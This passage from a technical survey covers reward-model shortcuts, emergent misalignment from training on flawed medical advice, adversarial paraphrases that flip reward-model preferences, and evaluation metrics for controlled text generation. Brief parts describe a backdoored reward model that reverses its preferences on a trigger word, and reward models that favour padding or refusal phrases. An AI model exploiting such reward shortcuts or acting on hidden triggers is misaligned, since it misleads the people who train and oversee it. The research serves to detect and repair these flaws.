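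Attribution methods highlighted the tag fairly well when the researchers knew about it and looked at images that contained it. The methods did worse with a blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight. They also highlighted the tag in models that ignored it, so highlighting a feature did not prove that the model used it. On images without the tag, which may be all that an unsuspecting user looks at, the attributions showed little sign of a problem.

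In a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model. Those who hadn't been warned about shortcuts gave models that used them a median of 3 when they saw an explanation and 4 when they didn't. So explanations made them a little more cautious, but didn't lead them to reject the models. Among people who had been warned, only one explanation method lowered the median to 2, and it requires the user to name the concept to test for in advance.

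Shortcuts could be easier to detect in text than in images, because a suspicious word, unlike a suspicious pixel, is readable. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2021 study of text classifiers by Bastings and others, in which an attribution method's success depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes, more hopefully than Adebayo and colleagues, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. The hardest cases for token weights are probably properties such as length or overall tone, which, like the blurred background, aren't confined to one place.

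### Odd-looking tokens that mattered

The tokens that matter may not be the ones people expect. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of flawed texts leads it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Masud and Parvez used 6,849 medical questions answered with fluent but wrong advice, and tried to identify which tokens in the advice were responsible.

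They scored each token by its log-ratio between a model already trained on the advice and the original model, much as TGDPO does. The highest-scoring 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total score.

Few of the top tokens were medical terms. In the Llama model, medical vocabulary made up 2.9% of all tokens but received 0.44% of the score among the top 1% of tokens. Words that made the advice sound certain or played down a risk, such as "completely", "perfectly", "safe" and "only", made up 5.3% of all tokens and received 12.9% of that score. A doctor reviewing these weights might well have rejected them, because the errors seemed to be in the medical content.

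Masud and Parvez then trained new, smaller models on the same advice. In one version, they set the loss to zero on the 40% of tokens with the highest scores. The tokens stayed in the text, but the model didn't learn to predict them. In another, they did the same with a random 40%. Each model answered eight non-medical questions 100 times, and GPT-4o judged which answers were misaligned.

| Training | Llama, misaligned answers | Qwen, misaligned answers |
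|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Without a random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Without the top 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The scores came from a larger model than the one they were tested on, which makes the result more impressive. But there was only one training run per condition, and the two masks differ in more than their choice of tokens. High-scoring tokens tend to be ones to which the original model gave low probability (the correlation is 0.68), and such tokens account for much of the loss. Masking the high-scoring tokens therefore removes more than 40% of what the model would have learned. The model's answers may have stayed harmless partly because it learned less overall.

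Masud and Parvez answer this by measuring how well the Llama model predicted flawed advice it hadn't seen. Masking the top tokens made perplexity 3.7 times higher on words of certainty than the random mask did, but only 1.3 times higher on medical words. This suggests the model still learned the medical content, although medical words may be fairly easy to predict from the question even without training.

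The role of certainty is less settled than the effect of the mask. Masud and Parvez compared words of certainty only with equally surprising words. In Llama, words of certainty were still overrepresented among the top tokens, but in Qwen most of the difference disappeared. So the scores found tokens that mattered in both models, but the claim that the model learned to sound too sure is well supported only for Llama.

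The random mask is a simple shuffled-weight test. For methods with graded weights, the test is to shuffle each response's weights among its tokens and train again with everything else unchanged. This is stricter than the random weights in TI-DPO's ablation if those were newly drawn, since new weights may be more or less spread out than the real ones. If the shuffled version does just as well, the benefit comes from having unequal or smaller weights, not from which tokens receive them.

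A fair shuffle should also hold fixed anything else that might explain the result. For TAME, that means swapping weights only between tokens that are about equally surprising. For TI-DPO, it means shuffling the gradient shares and leaving the position curve alone. Training results vary from run to run, so one shuffled run isn't enough. If placement made no difference, the real placement would still beat all of 19 shuffled ones 1 time in 20 by luck. Twenty training runs take a lot of compute for a large model, but they are feasible for the small ones that Masud and Parvez used.

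## What if the preference signal itself is misleading?

An attribution can describe a reward model perfectly and still put weight on the wrong words, because the reward model may be wrong about what people prefer. Suppose a reward model gives a reply 1.0 for being correct and 0.8 for being long, and nothing else affects the score. A reply that is both scores 1.8. Because the two effects add up, the Shapley values are 1.0 for correctness and 0.8 for length, so length gets 44% of the credit. A deletion test confirms this, since shortening the reply without losing any facts lowers the score by 0.8.

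Now suppose people care only about correctness. The attribution still accurately describes the model, which now mispredicts people's preferences. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the model predicts that 69% of people will prefer a long correct reply to a short correct one, when the true figure is 50%. If a method such as SCAR turns the credits into rewards, it will reward padding nearly as much as correctness.

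An ordinary accuracy test could miss a reward model's bias toward length. For example, a model might add 1.0 for a correct reply and 0.8 for every 100 extra words. If no reply in the test has more than 100 extra words, the model picks the right reply in every pair where only one is correct. But if training then produces a wrong reply with 200 extra words, that reply scores 1.6 and beats a short correct one, which scores 1.0.

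A reward model can pick up the 0.8 quite innocently. Let $w_c$ and $w_\ell$ be its weights for correctness and length, and suppose that the preferred reply in every training pair was both correct and longer. The loss on each pair is then

$$-\log \sigma(w_c + w_\ell)$$

which depends only on the sum. Weights of 1.0 and 0.8 fit the data exactly as well as 1.8 and 0, or 0 and 1.8. Real data are less extreme, but the more often two features occur together, the harder it is to tell from the labels which one people like.

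### Every word as an answer

When a reply is a single token, the reply's whole score belongs to that token. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used single-token replies to examine ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top 20 of a public leaderboard. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

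The models' word rankings differed more than their similar leaderboard positions might suggest. One small Gemma model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". A Llama model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also high. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words about violence, while the Llama model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code.

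Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for groups of people. In the Llama model, "homosexuals" scored −11.31, below "jihadists" at −11.06, while the top word scored 3.36. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately often in the rejected examples that developers use to teach harmlessness. If so, the correlation is spurious, because people were rejecting hateful replies, not the names of the groups in them. Token weights based on these scores could discourage a model from mentioning the groups at all.

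Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, even after adjusting for how positive they were. Reward models normally score full replies rather than one-word answers, so the exact rankings may not hold for a letter about a refund. However, Christian and colleagues report similar biases in longer sequences of tokens.

### Length, bullets and refusals

A ranking of single words can't reveal a shortcut such as length. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for this kind of feature:

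1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that is true or false for any text, such as "more than 300 words".
2. A second language model checks that the code matches the description, and software merges near-duplicates.
3. A statistical test looks for links between the patterns and the labels, then repeats the test on data set aside for this purpose.
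4. If there is a trained classifier to examine, a language model edits a pattern out of the texts while keeping their meaning, and the software measures whether the classifier's predictions change.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first three steps to RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses in six categories. The table shows how often responses had a given label with and without each feature. The last column follows from the published odds ratios.

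| Category | Feature of the response | Label | With feature | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Over 300 words | Rejected | 82% | 42% |
| Focus | More than 3 bullet points | Rejected | 81% | 41% |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Preferred | 89% | 24% |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 86% | 21% |
| Factuality | Section headers | Preferred | 47% | 24% |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 84% | 72% |

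The strongest link was in the safety category. When a prompt concerned personal information, responses containing a refusal phrase always had the preferred label (odds ratio 161). In the sixth category, precise instruction following, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the tests.

Length counts against a response in two of these categories, the opposite of the bias in the opening example. A reward model that favors long text would do badly on them, while one trained on data like theirs might learn to favor short text whether or not it was better.

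These are correlations in the benchmark's labels, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses them. A model may not use every such correlation. On another task, Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns linked to whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, then used step 4 to test whether two older language models relied on them. BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on only six. The pattern with the highest odds ratio had no clear effect on either model, although that test had just 27 examples.

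### The same answers, reworded

Another way to find a shortcut is to reword two responses and check whether the reward model still ranks them the same way. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests four reward models this way, starting from pairs that they rank correctly. The prompts come from two datasets, one about harmlessness and one about truthfulness.

In one test, a program finds the tokens with the largest gradients and asks GPT-4o to reword the text at those positions without changing its meaning. It repeats this until the reward model prefers the worse response. A second test gives the better response an added warning that it may be harmful, and gives the worse one an added sentence calling it helpful and safe. A third test uses a reward model that other researchers had trained to reverse its preferences when the prompt contains a trigger word.

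The paraphrasing program keeps searching until it finds a wording that reverses the preference, and the main results start from pairs where it found one. These results show that a change of wording can reverse a preference, but not how often an ordinary paraphrase would do so.

The researchers then looked for signs of the flips inside the models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates a model's internal state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. On the harmlessness data, a classifier using these features correctly distinguished original pairs from paraphrased, flipped ones 94.6% of the time for one 8-billion-parameter model. A classifier using the internal state directly was right 50.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. Some of the first classifier's accuracy might come from recognizing GPT-4o's style. Adding paraphrased pairs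 that didn't flip would help separate the effect of style from that of flipping.

Repairing the preferences was harder than detecting the flips. One method learns a correction to the reward from the sparse features, without retraining the reward model. On the same model and data, it restored the correct preference in 81.3% of the pairs with added sentences but only 20.5% of the paraphrased pairs. It preserved 94% to 96% of the preferences that had been correct before any rewording. Another method, which suppresses a fixed set of features, restored 29.5% of the paraphrased pairs but preserved only 86% of the originally correct preferences.

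All of this assumes that people would still prefer the same response after the change. That seems reasonable for a careful paraphrase. It is less convincing for the added sentences, because a warning attached to a reply gives readers some reason to trust the reply less, even if the warning is false.

### The right choice for the wrong reason

Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing a response, which makes it easier to see when they make the right choice for a bad reason. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of a model's correct choices that come with an unsound reason. In their example, someone froze during a presentation. One reply is sympathetic and happens to include a bulleted list, while the other is cold and clinical. The model correctly picks the sympathetic reply but gives the bulleted list as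 its reason.

To decide what counted as unsound, they had Google's Gemini-3-Pro write a reference explanation for each pair, then check whether the judge's explanation included the decisive points. The table shows the results on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people chose between responses and commented on them.

| Judge | Correct choice | Share of correct choices with an unsound reason | Correct choice and sound reason |
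|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

The four judges are within 4 points of each other on correct choices, but their reasons differ greatly. Gemini's 5.6% probably makes it look better than it is, because Gemini both wrote the reference explanations and did the checking. People checked a sample of only 53 cases, and Gemini's verdicts agreed well with theirs (F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect).

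The measure would also count a judge's good reason as unsound if it differed from the reference. On the two benchmarks without human comments, Gemini had to infer the reference reason from the label, and its instructions allowed it to cite tone or formatting if the responses didn't differ in any more important way. The measure doesn't test faithful attribution either, because a judge's written reason may have little to do with what determined its choice.

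Still, the reasons seem relevant to what happens in training. Lai and colleagues used Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B as judges to train copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model's average benchmark score improved with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

They also compared judges' HelpSteer3 results with the benchmark scores of the models trained on their verdicts. The correlation was 0.37 for correct choices alone and 0.95 for correct choices with sound reasons. Much of that gap seems to come from RRM-32B. For the six other judges with published training results, the correlations come to 0.81 and 0.90, so requiring sound reasons still improves the prediction, but by much less.

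R-Align trains a judge by giving it a reward of 1 only if both its choice and its reason are right. A cheaper open model does the checking during training. For Qwen3-14B, training on choices alone raised the share of correct choices from 74.1% to 75.5% but also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align raised correct choices to 76.3% and lowered spurious correctness to 29.2%.

The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 53.9 across eight benchmarks before this training. It reached 59.4 with the judge trained on choices alone and 61.7 with the R-Align judge. Both runs also had a fixed rule that gave −1 to any reply more than about 40% to 60% longer than a reference reply, so the results don't show that the better judge could prevent padding without that rule.

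### When length is what people want

That length rule would be a mistake if people wanted longer replies. A customer who asks how to appeal against a refused refund may prefer five numbered steps to a dense paragraph containing the same facts. If the reward model in the opening example weights length correctly, 69% of people will prefer the longer of two correct replies. Removing the length weight would lower the model's prediction to 50%, an error as large as the one in the earlier case but in the opposite direction.

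Refusal phrases in the safety category may also be part of a good answer. Refusing to reveal someone's home address is usually right, and that is hard to do without a word like "cannot". Ravuru and Srivastava make a similar point about film reviews, where "terrible" goes with a negative label because it expresses a negative opinion. They found strong links between sentiment words and labels in two sets of reviews. When they edited the words out but kept the sentiment, BERT's predictions changed by less than 1 percentage point on average, so they concluded that BERT wasn't using these words as shortcuts.

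A more direct test is to change only the suspect feature and ask people again. For length, it could work like this:

1. Take a correct reply and write a longer version with the same facts and tone.
2. Check that the longer version adds no promises and leaves out no conditions.
3. Show both versions in random order to people who don't know what the test is about, and ask which they prefer.
4. Compare their choices with the reward model's prediction for the same pairs.

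If the true share of people who prefer the longer version is 69%, about 50 independent judgments give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference from an even split. A result close to 50% from a larger group would mean the length weight is a shortcut. The answer may depend on the request, so the shop would have to test refund complaints separately from questions about how to appeal.

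It is hard to change a reply's length without changing anything else. Extra words either repeat what the reply already says, which may annoy people, or add information, which changes the content. Formatting is easier to change on its own, because the same sentences can appear as a paragraph or as bullets. Cheng and colleagues used a similar design in their experiment, which varied warmth separately from agreement with the user.

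Asking people again shows what they prefer, but they may still have missed something that matters. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive text, so a test of confident wording might find a strong preference that would disappear if people knew which statements were false. For features like this, it would make sense to ask for preferences both with and without telling people which statements are false.

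### Training pairs that separate features

If correctness and length always go together in the training data, the obvious fix is to add pairs in which they don't. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava (not the Srivastava behind UNMASK), Singh and colleagues (2025) use a language model to create these pairs. Their method, Crome, first has the model identify the attributes that make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or relevance, and then adds two kinds of pairs.

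The first kind changes one of these attributes. The model rewrites an answer to make it less accurate, for example, while changing as little else as possible, and the original becomes the preferred response. In the opening example, pairing a long correct reply with a long wrong one would increase the weight for correctness without changing the weight for length.

The second kind takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Since neither answer is any use there, the pair counts as a tie, and the reward model should give each a 50% chance of being preferred. If the answers differ only in length, the standard loss for such a tie is

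$$-\tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma(w_\ell) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma(-w_\ell)$$

The loss is 0.77 when the length weight is 0.8 and reaches its minimum, 0.69, when the weight is 0. With this approach, nobody has to list the shortcuts in advance, because any difference between two irrelevant answers should stop mattering.

Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, by up to 5.4 percentage points (one passage gives 4.5). The gains were largest in safety (about 13 points) and reasoning (about 7).

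Crome assumes that the true reward depends only on the question and the attributes that the language model names. Srivastava and colleagues treat length and formatting as spurious from the start. If customers want numbered steps and the language model doesn't list them as an attribute, the ties may train the reward model to ignore that preference. A flexible reward model could also fail in the opposite way, by learning to ignore length when an answer is irrelevant but still reward it when the answer is relevant. That would satisfy every tie without removing the shortcut.

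### Explanations that have to pass a test

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, try to find a particular reward model's shortcuts before repairing it. They train a language model to explain in words why the reward model scored one response above another. For each explanation, GPT-5.4-mini adds the named behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher one should fall. Explanations that pass both checks become the preferred examples for a round of DPO, and the rest become the rejected examples.

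After this training, 38% to 48% of explanations passed both checks, depending on the models used, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without special training. The trained explainer was therefore wrong about at least one direction more than half the time. Yet in 82% to 92% of cases, its explanations were enough to predict which response the reward model had scored higher. An explanation can evidently help predict a choice without correctly describing what the score depends on.

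He and colleagues then collected explanations for 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. They kept the explanations that passed the checks and used a language model to help filter out real signs of quality. This left six suspected biases: padding, polished style, repeating the user's own details, broadening the topic, decisive wording, and stating how uncertain an answer is.

To correct the biases, the reward model is trained on existing preference pairs in which GPT-4o has inserted one of the biases into the rejected response. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether reward models resist such biases. The comparison models were trained on the same number of ordinary preference pairs.

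| Reward model | Before | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with inserted biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (8 billion parameters) | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork (1.7 billion parameters) | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

More than half of the improvement came from extra training of any kind. The inserted biases added about 3 points for FsfairX, 2.5 for RM-Mistral and 0.4 for Skywork. On a separate test of general judging ability, scores rose or fell by less than 2 points.

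The method assumes that the filter can tell a bias from a real improvement. The choices He and colleagues report are debatable. They treat ordered steps as a sign of quality, but they treat friendly, validating language as possibly related to sycophancy, even though the clerk explicitly asked for warmth. They also count statements of uncertainty as a bias. In their example, the user says that a model's accuracy should be about 70%, give or take 2 points, and the biased reply adds an invented confidence level of 80–90%. That addition is worthless, but "between 68% and 72%" would have been more useful than the original answer, "around 70%".

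The pairs may also overcorrect, because the inserted feature appears only in rejected responses. If a short correct reply is always preferred to a long wrong one, the loss is $-\log \sigma(w_c - w_\ell)$, where $w_c$ is the weight on correctness and $w_\ell$ is the weight on length. With $w_c$ at 1.0, the loss is 0.60 when the length weight is 0.8, 0.31 when it is 0, and 0.15 when it is −0.8. Long enough training would therefore teach the reward model to penalize length instead of ignoring it. Crome's ties avoid this problem because their loss is lowest when the length weight is zero.

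Asking people again could give both methods better labels. If 50% of people prefer the longer of two correct replies, the pair should be labeled a tie. If 69% do, the target for that pair should be 0.69, and the loss is lowest when the length weight is 0.8.

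## What do automatic scores of control measure?

Asking people to compare replies takes time and money, so most researchers test control with software. They give a system several openings and a requested attribute, and have it continue each opening. They then use a classifier to measure control effectiveness, the share of continuations with that attribute. A system could reach 100% for positive sentiment by writing "great great great" every time, so researchers usually score fluency and diversity too.

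Every part of this test can vary. Lorandi and Belz cite three papers on sentiment control that each used a different set of openings and a different classifier, so nobody could tell from the published numbers which method worked best.

### Fluency and diversity in numbers

Perplexity comes from the probability $q(y)$ that a separate language model gives to a text $y$ of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T} \log q(y)\right)$$

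A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens had a typical probability of 1 in 20. Rare words raise perplexity even where they fit. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, corrects for this by subtracting the log-probability that each token has without any context, $\log q_1(y_t)$:

$$\text{SLOR}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\left(\log q(y) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q_1(y_t)\right)$$

Suppose "late" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 without context and 1 in 10 after "Your refund is", while "belated" has a probability of 1 in 100,000 without context and 1 in 1,000 after the same words. "Belated" raises perplexity more, but context makes both words 100 times more likely, so they contribute equally to SLOR.

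Perplexity and SLOR can rank the same system very differently. In Lorandi and Belz's sentiment tests, text from Falcon 40B Instruct, a general model from 2023, had an average perplexity of 3,119, compared with 17 to 129 for the specialized systems. By SLOR it ranked in the middle. They attribute the difference to wording that is fluent but uncommon. A few strange texts could also have dominated the average perplexity (99 texts at 20 and one at 10,000 average about 120). In addition, all seven specialized sentiment systems ran on GPT-2, and one of the two scoring models was a version of GPT-2, which may by itself have made their text look more probable.

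Distinct-n measures diversity as the number of different $n$-word sequences divided by the total number. "So sorry, so very sorry" has three different words out of five, a Distinct-1 of 60%, but its four word pairs are all different, a Distinct-2 of 100%. Longer texts tend to score lower because common words such as "the" repeat. Lorandi and Belz kept each system's own settings, which limited DExperts to 20 tokens per text and an older system, CTRL, to 256. DExperts had the highest Distinct-1 in the sentiment tests, 13.2%, and CTRL had 0.6% in the topic tests. Lorandi and Belz attributed CTRL's low score to its design, but length probably contributed.

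Fluency and diversity scores don't measure whether control worked. In sentiment control, BOLT was the most fluent system by both measures, but it produced the requested sentiment only 64% of the time.

### Twelve systems under one test

To compare systems on equal terms, Lorandi and Belz found 44 papers with methods for controlling sentiment, topic or keywords, but only 10 came with both code and trained models. They dropped two of these, then added two widely used baselines and two general models that they controlled with prompts. The resulting 12 systems continued about 7,200 openings from four shared datasets, with three random seeds. They tested one slow system's keyword control on only 35 openings. Three classifiers scored each output for sentiment or topic.

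The table shows sentiment control effectiveness in percent for seven systems. Prior CTG and DisCup steer GPT-2 with learned vectors placed before the text.

| System | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| DisCup | 92.9 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 91.5 |
| GeDi | 95.0 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 91.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, plain instruction | 90.6 | 92.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 |
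| PPLM | 74.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| CAT-PAW | 61.2 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 61.1 |
| DExperts | 50.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

GeDi ranks first with two of the classifiers and fourth in this group with the third classifier. The ranking also depends on how the classifiers are combined. GeDi ranks third by average score, but if each text gets the label that most classifiers choose, its score rises to 97.4% and it ranks first.

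The classifiers' own errors offer a likely explanation. Let $\pi$ be the true share of outputs with the attribute, $s$ the share of those that the classifier recognizes, and $f$ the share of the others that it wrongly accepts. The measured share is

$$m = \pi s + (1 - \pi) f$$

Lorandi and Belz tested the sentiment classifiers on Yelp customer reviews. DeBERTa recognized 73% of the positive reviews and T5 recognized 97%. Their published precision figures imply that DeBERTa mislabeled about 1.5% of the negative reviews as positive, and T5 about 6.6%. At these rates, if 80% of a system's outputs were positive, DeBERTa would label 59% of them all positive and T5 would label 79%. GeDi scored nearly perfectly on requests for negative text and lower on requests for positive text, as one would expect if DeBERTa was missing positive texts.

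Averaging reduces the influence of any one classifier but doesn't show which is right. It also does little to correct mistakes the classifiers have in common, and two of the three sentiment classifiers may share some because they were trained on the same collection of film-review sentences.

The choice of openings also affects the scores. Sentiment scores were often higher on a popular test set, the 35 openings that PPLM's developers used, than across all the datasets. PPLM scored 82% on that set and 74% overall, though Prior CTG scored about a point lower there than overall.

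When a request has several parts, the score depends on how researchers count partial success. Asked for a sentiment and a topic together, Prior CTG got the sentiment right 85.5% of the time and the topic 64.9%. Papers have typically reported the average, here 75.2%, but only 53.9% of the texts had both. The gap is even larger for keywords. With a plain instruction, Llama 2 used at least one of four requested words in 90% of its texts and all four in 28%. For a clerk who needs a reply to be both warm and formal, or to include both the date and the amount, only the share of texts that meet every requirement is relevant.

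### Reported scores and new ones

For six systems, Lorandi and Belz could compare their results with the original papers' results on the same openings.

| System | Attribute | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Sentiment | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| Prior CTG | Topic | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| DisCup | Sentiment | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| DExperts | Sentiment | 95.4 | 50.5 |
| BOLT | Sentiment | 80.1 | 64.9 |
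| PPLM | Sentiment | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| CAT-PAW | Sentiment | 52.1 | 65.2 |
| CAT-PAW | Topic | 49.1 | 76.5 |

Five scores fell and three rose. The correlation between the two columns is 0.31, which is not statistically significant with eight pairs. Lorandi and Belz conclude that published claims may substantially misrepresent what the systems can do.

DExperts strongly affects that correlation, and its new score seems to come from a fault in the replication. Half the test's prompts request positive text and half request negative, so a system that ignores the request scores 50%. DExperts scored 50.5%. Its alpha is listed as 0.0 in the settings. If alpha is the steering strength, as seems likely, steering was switched off and the test measured ordinary GPT-2. Without DExperts, the correlation rises to about 0.74, just short of significance with seven pairs. That result would be much less alarming,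 though it would still leave room for sizeable differences.

A system called Multi CTG shows the same sign of trouble. It got the sentiment right 50.1% of the time, the topic (one of four) 24.9% of the time, and both 12.5% of the time. Text written without regard to the request would get 50%, 25% and 12.5%.

The topic ranking is also hard to trust because CAT-PAW and PPLM had settings that matched only one of the four topics, science and technology, on which all the systems did best. This may help explain why CAT-PAW's topic score rose so much.

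Lorandi and Belz also conclude that specialized methods consistently beat general models, but that ranking is a poor guide to choosing a system in 2026. Both general models date from 2023, and Llama 2 with a plain instruction already came within 2 points of the best sentiment score. Adding examples to the prompt made Llama 2 do worse, possibly because of the examples used. In the prompts for two of the four datasets, the example of "positive sentiment" was a neutral sentence about the cooling of the Moon's interior.

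The study's most reliable result is that different classifiers can give the same outputs very different scores. This holds even if DExperts was run incorrectly. The study used no human judges, so it can't show which classifier came closest to how readers would judge the outputs.

### When the controller and the test share a measure

A score is harder to interpret when the system was built to raise it. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually clear example, partly because it discusses the problem openly. The goal was to generate English reading passages at five levels of difficulty, measured by averaging four readability formulas that each estimate a US school grade. Level 1 covers grades 6 to 8, and level 5 covers grades 14 to 20.

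With a single prompt, three commercial models hit the requested band in only 21.1% to 31.6% of 114 attempts. Passages meant for the two easiest levels came out about 2 to 3 grades below the middle of the band, and those meant for the two hardest came out about 9 to 12 grades above it.

The closed loop starts from an existing passage and works as follows:

1. Ordinary code computes the average grade and stops if it lies within the band.
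2. Otherwise, a language model replaces words, restructures sentences, or does both.
3. The code rejects the edit if it loses too many names, numbers and keywords, or if it neither reaches the band nor brings the grade closer to the middle.
4. The process repeats for up to five rounds.

In 240 runs, the loop succeeded 92.5% to 98.8% of the time, depending on the model, and took fewer than two rounds on average. Two models were used in both tests, and one of them rose from 21.1% with the single prompt to 98.8% with the loop. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loop, because the single prompt had to produce a passage from scratch while the loop edited an existing one.

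Zhou and colleagues call their success figures "close to tautological" as a statement about text difficulty, because the loop edits a passage until it meets the criterion used in the test. Some runs never reached the target range, so the experiment does show that the loop can usually bring a chosen number into a chosen range. It doesn't show whether anyone would find the passage easier to read.

Flesch-Kincaid, one of the four formulas, shows how the number and the difficulty can come apart:

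$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

A 20-word sentence with 30 syllables has a grade of 9.9. Putting a full stop in the middle lowers it to 6.0, even if the two halves make no sense apart. Shuffling the words within a sentence doesn't change the grade.

The check on content is just as narrow. If $R_e$, $R_n$ and $R_k$ are the shares of names, numbers and keywords that survive an edit, the fidelity score is

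$$0.45 R_e + 0.35 R_n + 0.20 R_k$$

and an edit normally needs at least 0.72. The accepted passages averaged 0.92 to 0.93. The clerk's draft contains four numbers: 4471, 3, 42.50 and 14. An edit that dropped the 14 but kept everything else would score 0.91 and pass comfortably, although the customer would no longer know when the refund was due. Changing "cannot refund" to "can refund" would probably cost nothing. Zhou and colleagues point out that "increased by 20 percent" could become "decreased by 20 percent" in the same way.

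Circularity also occurs with classifiers, where it can make a system with no control appear to succeed. Suppose a system writes only cold replies, and a warmth classifier wrongly accepts 10% of them. If the system makes up to five independent attempts and keeps the first that the classifier accepts, it gets an accepted reply in 41% of cases. A paper that reported this classifier's score would claim 41% control, although none of the replies is warm. A second classifier with the same error rate but unrelated errors would accept only a tenth of those replies, or 4% of all cases.

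Training can exploit a classifier's errors in a similar way. De Langis and colleagues tested their models with the classifiers that had supplied the training rewards. The link between system and classifier is weaker in Lorandi and Belz's study, where the DeBERTa classifiers came from the team behind Prior CTG. There is no sign that this helped Prior CTG, whose topic score was 80% with that team's classifier and 86% to 87% with the other two.

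Using the same measure to control the text and to test it is fine when the measure is exactly what the user wants. If the shop requires every reply to contain "14 March", the program can search for those words both while writing and in the test, and a 100% score means that every reply contains them. Using the same measure becomes a problem when it stands in for something else, as a grade does for difficulty or a classifier's label does for warmth.

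### Which values can a model reach?

An average score can also hide kinds of request that a model never fulfils. Suppose a shop asks for casual replies half the time and formal ones the other half. A system that always writes formally scores 50%, the same as one that succeeds on half the requests of each kind, even though the first never writes casually.

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) borrow two ideas from control theory to separate such cases. (This is a different Cheng from the one who studied sycophancy.) A value is reachable from a given starting text if some allowed input leads the model to produce it. A model is controllable over a range of values if it can reach all of them from every starting text. In practice, the researchers estimate which values a model can reach from most starting texts, such as 90%.

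Nobody can try every prompt, so they estimate reachability by sampling. For a scale cut into $N$ bins, suppose an output falls in a certain bin with probability at least $p$ when the researcher draws prompts from a chosen set. The chance that $m$ independent tries all miss that bin is at most $(1-p)^m$, so the chance of missing at least one such bin is at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, the researcher needs

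$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}$$

and at least $N$ tries. With 10 bins and both $p$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, that comes to 104 tries. If none of them lands near a given level of formality, the researcher can be 95% confident that prompts of this kind produce it less than 5% of the time. A cleverer prompt might still reach it.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to write stories at specific levels of formality, which a neural scorer measured from 0 to 1. After each attempt, they told the model the requested and measured formality and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could cover the whole scale within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Even with the feedback, the models often overshot the target instead of settling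 on it.

A model could cover the whole formality scale without delivering the level requested, for example by writing casually when asked for formality and formally when asked for casualness. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured the average distance between the request and the result. For Qwen3-4B with examples, the median across starting texts was 0.09. For the larger Qwen 14B without examples, the average distance was about 0.25, not far below the 0.33 that random formality levels would give. Accuracy also varied by attribute. Gemma3-4B matched requested text lengths almost perfectly but was much less accurate with formality.

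These guarantees apply only to the chosen prompts, starting texts and scorer. For example, a shop testing whether its model can write warmly to angry customers would need to sample from the complaints it receives. Even then, it would learn only what scores the model can reach on the shop's warmth classifier.

### Distance from a target

A hit rate treats a near miss and a wild one alike. When the request is a number, the mean absolute error is more informative:

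$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |h(y_i) - c_i|$$

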